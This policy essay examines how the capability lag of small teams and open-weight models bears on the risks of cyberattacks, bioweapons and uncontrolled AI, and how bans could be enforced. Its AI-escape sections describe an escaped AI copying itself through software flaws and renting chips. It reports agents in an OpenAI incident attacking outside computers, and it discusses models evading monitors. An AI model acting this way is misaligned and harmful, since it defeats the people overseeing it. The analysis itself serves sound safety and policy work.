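Even if governments restrict research, some small team will probably build a system that the leading companies had years earlier. How much harm it could do depends on what everyone else can do by then. If defenders with newer systems can block the harm, the team's lag protects people, and a regulator can let old capabilities spread. If nobody can block it, the capability is as dangerous as when it first appeared, and only a limit on the capability itself would help. Cyberattacks come closest to the first case and biological weapons to the second. AI that escapes human control could fall under either.

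### Cyberattacks

Software favours defenders because they can remove the weakness an attacker needs. A company with a strong model can search its own code and fix what it finds, and a weaker model that later looks for the same flaws finds nothing. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at about 420. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says the company had long considered it unrealistic to eliminate exploits and had tried only to make them too expensive for most attackers, but now thinks defenders can win "decisively".

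A fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose attackers become able to find a flaw L months after defenders have fixed it, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every H months. When attackers find the flaw, the share of machines still exposed is

(1/2)^(L ÷ H)

With a lead of 6.5 months and a half-life of one month, about 1 percent are still exposed. If the half-life is three months, the figure is 22 percent. Cutting the lead to three months raises the two figures to 12.5 and 50 percent.

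The lead can also disappear the moment defenders publish a fix, because the changed code shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, even though the Windows source code isn't public. Weaker models can also do this. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, L is the few days or weeks an attacker needs to study the patch, no matter how far ahead the defenders' models are.

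### How long defenders have

Most estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The estimates vary because they measure different things.

| Estimate | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | Best open-weight and closed models on general tests |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | Average gap on a general capability index since January 2026 |
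| AISI, mid-2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity index |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 or 8–10 months | Public tests or private tests |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | A year or less | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card |

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an earlier comparison based on the same firm's index, shows open models' lag shrinking from nearly ten months in late 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds a much longer lag on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers can train for the public ones. A planner should therefore treat three months as the low end for general ability.

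The hacking tests are more relevant to defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got as far as a closed model from November 2025. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months. The simulation had no active defenders, so the tests measure an attacker's ability, not its chance of success against a well-run company.

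Even within cybersecurity, the lag depends on the task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at building exploits. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, delayed publishing the parameters by two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, but two weeks adds little to a lag of six months.

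The one-year figure concerns the cost of running a model. After a year, anyone with a good gaming computer can run a system about as capable as the frontier was a year earlier, without using a cloud company that might notice. The estimate is from August 2025 and may be out of date. The blog post *a year to fix security* argues that almost anyone with some savings can now run a small version of GLM-5.3 day and night, and that cyberattacks therefore need hardly any human involvement.

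All these lags are shorter than the 3.2 years that the $1 million team would wait to train the $100 million model itself at *a* = 3, because someone else has already paid to train the open-weight models. A ban on large training runs would stop new models of this kind, but nobody could recall the existing copies. Attackers would then have to wait for training costs to fall, while defenders could keep using the best existing models until they had fixed most of the flaws those models can find. For cyberattacks, a frozen frontier is therefore less worrying than one would expect from the shrinking gap, at least until a secret project builds something stronger.

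### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest recent test involved PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in it that seemed impossible to exploit, so the maintainers did not fix them. In 2026, a team at the security firm Calif used AI to develop working exploits (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). The combined attack, PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation and the researchers spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October.

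Some attackers began before the fix came out. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October. The security firm OffSeq, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) states that the flaw had leaked, while Whittaker thinks the details mostly stayed secret and that a few skilled attackers either stole them or found the flaws themselves.

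On 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers, but the security commentator Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of real breaches. As far as Sanabria could tell, none of the publicly available exploits worked.

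Later accounts are less reassuring. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports on 29 October that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers identified about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 suitable targets in four countries, and broke into 24. Two of the 24 appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the American government, and Dream thinks the attackers probably still have access to its network. Most of the attacks took place two or three days after the fix came out.

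Dream found traces of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, and of Anthropic's coding tool. The attackers seemed to have written the exploit themselves, tailoring it to one make of firewall and combining it with a separate Linux flaw. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) also describes the campaign as AI-assisted. In a headline in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, Ferreira (2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

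The defenders' lead probably prevented a wave of attacks by ordinary criminals, but it didn't stop a skilled group from breaking into valuable targets within days. OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, which Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*, is therefore incomplete. Defenders were also lucky that the flaws were unusually hard to exploit. With an easier flaw, the slow spread of fixes would have mattered much more. Unlike Firefox, which can update itself, PHP also runs inside old routers and storage devices that their owners may never update. By early December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. We can't tell from the small number of known breaches, because the emergency response may have kept it small.

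### Biological weapons

Biological defence can't keep pace with the frontier in the same way. A stronger model might design a vaccine faster, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast. If a small team could make a pathogen that spread across the world in three months, it would hardly matter whether the defenders' best model was one year ahead or five.

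The level of AI an attacker needs depends partly on defences. If every supplier screens orders for synthetic DNA, an attacker might need a better model to get around the screening. But physical defences improve only when people build them, so a regulator couldn't raise the limit on AI capability just because a company had trained a larger model.

The short open-weight lag is more worrying in biology than in cybersecurity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the potentially harmful tasks in either field. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. Neither result proves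 that GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon. But if an open-weight model with that ability followed four months after a frontier one, governments would have time to warn DNA suppliers but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

### AI that escapes human control

Suppose a small team's AI escapes when lawful developers have much stronger systems. Those systems might already have fixed the software flaws the escaped AI would use to copy itself, and could monitor networks for signs of it. The escaped AI would also have to steal or rent chips, while the systems opposing it already had plenty. Its escape would then resemble a cyberattack by a weak opponent, and the gap in capability would offer real protection.

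This protection depends on whether people can trust the stronger systems with access to power grids and data centres. If developers haven't learned to make AI reliable, a more capable system is a greater danger than the one it is supposed to contain.

An escaped AI can be dangerous without being the strongest system in the world if it can use a weapon that nobody can stop. One that could make a deadly pathogen would be dangerous even if lawful AIs were far more intelligent, because hospitals would be no better prepared. Containment therefore works only against harms that stronger AI can block.

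A capability lead also can't protect against the first system to become dangerous, because by definition no stronger system exists. The agents that attacked outside computers during OpenAI's 2026 incident came from a leading company, so probably no one had a much more capable AI to use against them. A lead over small teams makes their systems easier to contain, but it doesn't make the leader's own system safe. Supporters of a fixed-level ban can accept that containment might work later and still argue that the world may not survive the first failure.

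### Whether cheap models will converge on the best

In any of these cases, defenders would be less protected if spending more on training stopped buying a useful advantage. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT expect this in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. A 2026 MIT research brief summarises their argument, which compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at the same amount and increases its spending 3.6-fold a year.

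The argument uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss, or error in predicting text, falls with effective compute C:

loss = E + k ÷ C^α

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never completely predictable. As compute C grows, the loss approaches E, and each further increase lowers the loss by less. Both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader approaches E faster but eventually has little left to gain, while the meek developer continues to improve.

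The table shows a simple version in which algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as in the brief, chips improve 1.4-fold a year, and α is 0.15, an illustrative value. The loss columns give the removable part of the loss as a percentage of its starting value.

| Year | Leader's compute advantage | Meek model's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47-fold | 54 | 30 | 24 |
| 5 | 600-fold | 36 | 14 | 22 |
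| 10 | 370,000-fold | 13 | 2 | 11 |
| 15 | 220 million-fold | 5 | 0.3 | 4 |

The gap is widest after about three and a half years and then shrinks, even though the leader's compute advantage keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that rules for large companies will work only for a limited time, and that governments may eventually have to regulate data, algorithms and new research as well.

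The performance effect leads to the opposite forecast. At any given time the richer developer still has the better model, and a small difference in loss might separate a model that can carry out a long attack from one that fails halfway. Loss is a poor measure of such differences in capability, as the nearly identical pretraining losses of Anthropic's three Claude Sonnet models showed.

Other scales don't show the gap closing. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 tests into one scale, on which capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If the leader's compute advantage grows 3.6-fold a year, the gap on that scale widens by 0.168 × ln(3.6), or about 0.22 units a year. After ten years it would be about twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That projection is also uncertain, since it extends a relationship measured on 12 models to an enormous difference in compute.

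The MIT argument is most convincing for tasks with a ceiling, such as answering exam questions. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences can matter when AI systems compete against each other. They are also unsure whether their model applies to AI that learns from synthetic data and goes beyond imitating people. Reinforcement learning can also take AI beyond imitation, so the leaders' advantage in hacking or scientific research may last much longer than their advantage in predicting text.

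For biological weapons, this dispute matters much less, because the meek model gets better every year under both accounts.

### A hidden project under Plan A and Plan S

Danger from an absolute level of capability and danger from a gap to defenders can favour opposite policies. Plan A would keep lawful AI advancing under supervision until about 2040. The AI Futures Project also discusses Plan S, a global shutdown of advanced AI development. A reader proposed a version in which governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. One Plan A author thinks this version might be at least as good as Plan A, but worries that a country could secretly keep 100,000 chips.

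Under Plan A, such a project would have about a thousandth of the chips that the scenario assigns to AI research in early 2029, and its share would shrink as lawful data centres grew. The group estimates that every tenfold cut in compute makes the final acceleration six times slower, so the project would progress about 216 times (6^3) more slowly than a single project using all those chips. It could copy published research, but its government would gain little advantage from a system that lawful developers had long surpassed.

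Under Plan S, the author imagines that by 2040 people have adapted to life without the chip industry and are still negotiating how to restart AI development safely. The hidden project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and superintelligence could follow a few years later. With lawful development shut down, nobody else is close. The author doesn't think it's obvious which plan would turn out better.

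The plans rank differently when judged by the hidden project's absolute capability. If its 100,000 chips are H100s, they can perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year of training. Under the author's assumptions for Plan S, that is equivalent to between 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP with 2030 algorithms. Under Plan A, even if regulators halved algorithmic progress from *a* = 3, published methods would improve about 240-fold in ten years, making the same year of training equivalent to 3×10^29 FLOP. The hidden project could therefore build a more capable system under Plan A, although it would be further behind the lawful developers.

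If the main fear is a pathogen that nobody can stop, Plan S is safer, because the hidden project would have the weaker system. If the fear is that one government will use secret AI to dominate the others, Plan A is safer. If the fear is an AI that escapes, Plan A is better only if its lawful systems are trustworthy enough to help contain it.

Plan S would also slow small private teams much more. A 10- to 100-fold gain over ten years means *a* is between about 1.26 and 1.58. If chips became no cheaper, a team with $1 million and access to those algorithms would need 10 to 20 years to afford the $100 million capability, compared with 3.2 years at *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4. The wait would be longer if destroying chips made the remaining ones more expensive. But scarce chips would do little against a low-compute algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, and under Plan S no stronger lawful AI would exist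 to respond.

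## What a prohibition can measure and enforce

Whichever of these dangers a government wants to prevent, its inspectors need a quantity they can check before any harm occurs. Nobody can safely test whether an AI could destroy humanity, so a law has to limit something else that tends to rise with capability. There are six main candidates.

| What the law limits | What it tracks | What it misses about a small team | How to update it to hold a fixed level |
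|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A fixed level, but only if the limit keeps falling | Better methods, and training that starts from an open-weight model | Divide by *a* every year |
| Effective compute | A fixed level | Methods the regulator hasn't seen | Re-estimate *a* every year |
| Pretraining loss | A fixed level of text prediction | Everything after pretraining | Tighten as later training improves |
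| Capability tests | A fixed level, or the frontier if the pass mark moves | Models that nobody submits | Replace leaked questions and retest old models |
| Chips held | How much training an owner could do in a year | Rented chips and patient teams | Divide by *a*, and also by the gain in chip speed if the law counts chips |
| Spending | The frontier, if the limit rises with the leaders' budgets | Cheap projects | Divide by *a* × *h* every year |

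Inspectors can find chips without the owner's help by checking sales records or a building's power use. They need access to the model to measure its loss or test scores, so those measures suit developers who have registered with the regulator but don't help inspectors find a team that hasn't.

### A constant compute limit

Compute is the usual measure because inspectors can verify it. Scher and colleagues rely on frontier training's need for thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A developer can also calculate a run's compute before starting, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance.

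The weakness of a compute limit is that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. If a capability needs C FLOP today and the law allows L, the capability becomes legal to build after

years = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(a)

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today fits under a limit of 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 years if *a* = 3, 2 years if *a* = 10, and about 1.5 years if *a* = 20. A developer can then legally build a model that does everything the limit was meant to prevent.

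To hold capability constant, the regulator has to divide the limit by *a* every year.

| Years from now | Limit at a = 3 | Limit at a = 10 | Limit at a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3×10^23 | 10^23 | 5×10^22 |
| 2 | 10^23 | 10^22 | 2.5×10^21 |
| 3 | 4×10^22 | 10^21 | 10^20 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 10^20 | 6×10^18 |

At *a* = 3, the limit drops from 10^24 to 10^22 in 4.2 years. The draft treaty currently lets anyone train below 10^22 without asking permission. At *a* = 10, the limit falls below the compute Karpathy used to reproduce GPT-2 for $73 after 4.4 years. Progress would probably slow before then, because many methods save less compute in small runs and a very small model may not be able to store enough knowledge, so the lowest figures in the table are unlikely to be needed.

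Drafters could write the yearly cut into the law. The limit would then keep falling even if the United States and China deadlocked, whereas under MIRI's draft a deadlock lets capability rise. But drafters would have to assume a value of *a*. If they assume threefold progress and the true rate is tenfold, the effective compute that developers can legally use still grows 3.3-fold a year. If they assume tenfold and the true rate is threefold, the limit tightens 3.3 times faster each year than it needs to and restricts harmless projects.

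### Where the limit meets ordinary hardware

A limit on chips held supports a limit on training, because it caps how much compute an owner can use without inspectors noticing. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 1.26×10^22 FLOP in a year of training. To keep an owner below a limit L for T years, inspectors have to find every cluster larger than

number of H100s = L ÷ (T × 1.26×10^22)

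A developer would need about 40 H100s to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in two years. Once the limit has fallen to 10^23, they would need four, and at 10^22, less than half the capacity of one.

Better chips make the problem worse. The next table shows when hardware of a given price could reach the falling limit with a year of training, if chips improve 1.4-fold a year. It assumes a good gaming card does a fifth of an H100's useful work.

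| Hardware used for a year | FLOP today | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2×10^23 | 1.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |
| One H100 | 1.3×10^22 | 3.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| One gaming card | 2.5×10^21 | 4.2 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

Someone who left a home computer training for a year could therefore break the ban by early 2031 if *a* = 3, or in early 2029 if *a* = 10.

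Enforcement costs grow as the hardware gets cheaper. Suppose a yearly inspection costs $5,000. That is 1 percent of the price of a $500,000 cluster of 16 H100s, but twice the price of a $2,500 gaming computer. Inspecting 100 million gaming computers would cost $500 billion a year. Governments could reduce the cost by inspecting a random sample, but a sample of one in a hundred would probably miss a single secret project.

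Monitoring built into the chips would be much less burdensome. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms that would show whether a chip is training a model or just running one, so that owners could do more with their chips and face fewer intrusive inspections. Until those mechanisms exist, they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access. Even if every new chip had such a mechanism, the gaming cards already in people's homes would not. The limit would take 5.4 years at *a* = 3, or 2.6 years at *a* = 10, to fall to the amount of computation that one of today's cards can do in a year of training.

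The loss of liberty is harder to reduce than the cost. Data centres already admit auditors, and few people would consider an inspection there an invasion of privacy. To learn what a home computer is doing, an inspector has to enter someone's house or watch the machine remotely. In the United States, a search of a home normally requires a warrant based on evidence of a crime, and owning a graphics card isn't such evidence. Toner's comparison to a shrinking uranium requirement fits this stage well, and the stage arrives within about four years at the slowest of the three rates.

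The main alternative is to restrict research, which lowers *a* and so slows the fall in the limit. If restrictions halved the speed of algorithmic progress from *a* = 3, the gaming card would become a problem after almost seven years instead of 4.2. A government would then limit what thousands of researchers can publish in order to postpone searching the homes of millions of people. That seems better if the restrictions work, but the delay they add is under three years.

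### Effective compute and spending

A law could account for better algorithms by limiting effective compute. It could set the limit at 10^24 FLOP using the methods of 2026 and multiply the compute of each later run by the efficiency gained since then. Whether a run was legal would then depend on the regulator's estimate of that gain, and a defendant could easily find an expert to testify for a lower one. If efficiency grows by a factor of *a* = 3 each year, a run of 5×10^22 FLOP two years from now counts as 4.5×10^23, less than half the limit. At *a* = 10, the same run counts as 5×10^24, five times the limit.

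The regulator could avoid this by publishing one official conversion factor a year, but the rule would then be the same as a falling compute limit. Because the same factor would apply to every developer, a team whose secret method was ten times as efficient as the public ones could train a model with ten times the permitted effective compute and still appear to comply. To catch that, inspectors would have to read the team's code, which they can do only if they know the team exists.

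Limits on spending go out of date fastest, because cheaper chips and better algorithms both reduce the money needed to reach a given capability. To hold capability at a fixed level, a spending limit would have to fall 4.2-fold a year at *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4. A small team with $1 million could rent 1,000 H100s for 26 days, so a limit on chips owned would also miss it unless cloud companies had to report their customers.

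Knowing how a company spends its compute is more useful when the aim is to slow the leaders. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, a company would log every job its chips perform, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and might publish the totals every two weeks. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat.

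A measurement accurate to within 6 percent can show whether a company has cut its research by half, but it is far too imprecise to enforce a low compute limit. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

Someone also has to decide which jobs count. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much as capabilities research than too little, since companies will relabel their work to get around the rule. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that take little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, but everything a small team does takes little compute by that standard.

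### Pachocki's case for limiting loss

A limit on pretraining loss would not require estimating *a*. A model with a given loss predicts text equally well whether it took 10^26 FLOP to train or 10^24, so the limit wouldn't have to fall as algorithms improved.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to measure a model's loss. A tester gives the model text it hasn't seen and notes the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41 percent, because e^−0.90 is 0.41. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to about 50 percent.

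In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, new and unexpected capabilities will mostly follow improvements in prediction. The measure would also keep working if AI took over the research, since it depends only on the finished base model.

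To support the proposal, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one.

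Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

Nobody can yet say which loss corresponds to which danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. Compute limits have the same problem, but it matters more for a loss limit, whose main attraction is that it shouldn't have to change. A regulator who set it at the wrong level would have to change it anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord is also concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but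 possible, given how little text OpenAI used.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan welcomed the publication and responded with Anthropic's own curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives losses between 0.902 and 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not the upper bound that a ban needs.

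A longer comparison supports him. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast partway through that period, in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A regulator who tracked only loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

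The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers can cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his view that a company could change its training to make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same objection in the comments on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a known set of text, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. A secret and varied test set would help, but keeping it secret could be hard because companies collect nearly all the text they can find.

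The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated environments. According to 凤凰网, the company has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

Stein-Perlman also warns that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes the same point to Anthropic. Capability could then jump once the companies lifted the limit or someone stole the methods. A small team would benefit too, since the cost of reaching the permitted loss would keep falling.

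The mismatch between companies' figures is easier to fix. Loss is an average per token, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a loss of 1.2 per word. The one that uses 1.2 tokens per word has a loss of 1.0 per token, while the one that uses 1.5 has a loss of 0.8 and looks closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, as long as everyone uses the same text.

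Kaplan would keep measuring loss but add three other measures:

- the general capability of the finished model
- its ability to evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

He wants independent auditors working inside the companies to verify the results, including those for unreleased models. These measures work better for the leading companies, because a company that keeps one number low will probably show its progress in another. But they don't give a regulator a new way to find a small team. A team that downloads a permitted open-weight model and improves it through reinforcement learning doesn't change the base model's pretraining loss, and it has no auditor to run the other tests.

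### Capability tests and the METR update

Capability tests are the only candidate that measures something close to what the law is meant to prevent. Kaplan prefers an index like Epoch AI's, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic built a private version using about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. An international limit would require a single version that no company controlled. Such an index ranks models better than it measures the distance between them, but a ranking is enough for a ban, which depends only on whether a model is above or below a line.

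It is getting harder to decide whether a model exceeds a fixed capability limit. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes about half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly 15 months of progress. A regulator enforcing a 24-hour limit could not have determined from this estimate whether the model was legal.

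The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and METR had few longer ones. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and cost $480,000 at the $150 an hour METR used in its speedrun study. Keeping up with the frontier for another year would require tasks eight times as long and cost nearly $4 million. A government can afford that, but recruiting experts to spend six weeks on each task could take longer than training the next model.

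A fixed threshold avoids part of this expense. An assessor can repeat the same trial every year to find out whether a model can help novices make a weapon, even though the best models passed it long ago. Measurement is hardest for thresholds that no model has clearly reached, such as the ability to take over AI research. Much of that research requires judgement, which nobody can score automatically. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

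These low scores are reassuring about today's models, but they measure only what the models achieved with the tools and instructions METR gave them. Someone may later get better results from the same model, so a regulator would have to retest old models as methods improve. The scores also conflict with METR's separate study of Anthropic, which Newsroom America describes as finding that AI might be doubling the company's rate of progress. But METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from that study had several plausible interpretations. If evaluators inside the company can't settle how close it is to automating research, a ban triggered only by a clear test result could come too late.

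Capability tests also come late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Inspectors could reduce the risk this creates by testing a model at intervals during training and stopping the run at the first warning. That works only for supervised runs, so a ban that used capability tests would still need a compute limit to decide which runs to supervise.

### The thresholds now in law

Existing laws use compute as a filter to decide which developers have to take extra precautions. None of the three main laws bans a training run. The last column of the table shows when the $1 million team could afford enough compute to cross each threshold, if the price of compute falls 1.4-fold a year.

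| Law | Threshold | Who may change it | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 7 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The state legislature | 14 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | The state legislature | 14 |

The European threshold is the lowest and the easiest to change. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Commission can amend the number to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users.

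The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so its standard moves with the frontier even though its compute threshold is a fixed number. As the frontier advances, this definition gives the Commission a reason to raise the threshold. If the Act were meant to hold a fixed level of capability, better algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold, because models could reach that level with less compute. A more efficient training method can therefore support either change, depending on which standard the Commission thinks it is enforcing.

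California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. New York also wrote its threshold into the statute. Both thresholds already miss part of the frontier, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California's revenue test makes sense for a law about company safety policies, because it spares start-ups the paperwork. But a private team with no revenue would avoid the heavier duties whatever it built.

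A small team could reach a fixed capability level without crossing any of the three thresholds. At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.4, the $1 million team can build the $100 million capability after 3.2 years, using about 3×10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. By the time the team could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, about seven years from now, algorithms would be about 2,600 times as efficient. Its first model above the European threshold would therefore be equivalent to one trained today with 2.6×10^28 FLOP, roughly 50 times the compute of the largest known run.

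The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly solves this problem, because it doesn't depend on compute. But the Act covers models that a provider puts on the European market, and a team that kept its model private would have no reason to tell anyone about it. Lowering the thresholds to 10^24 wouldn't change that. None of the three laws requires people who own or rent AI chips to register them, so a regulator would have no list of places to look.
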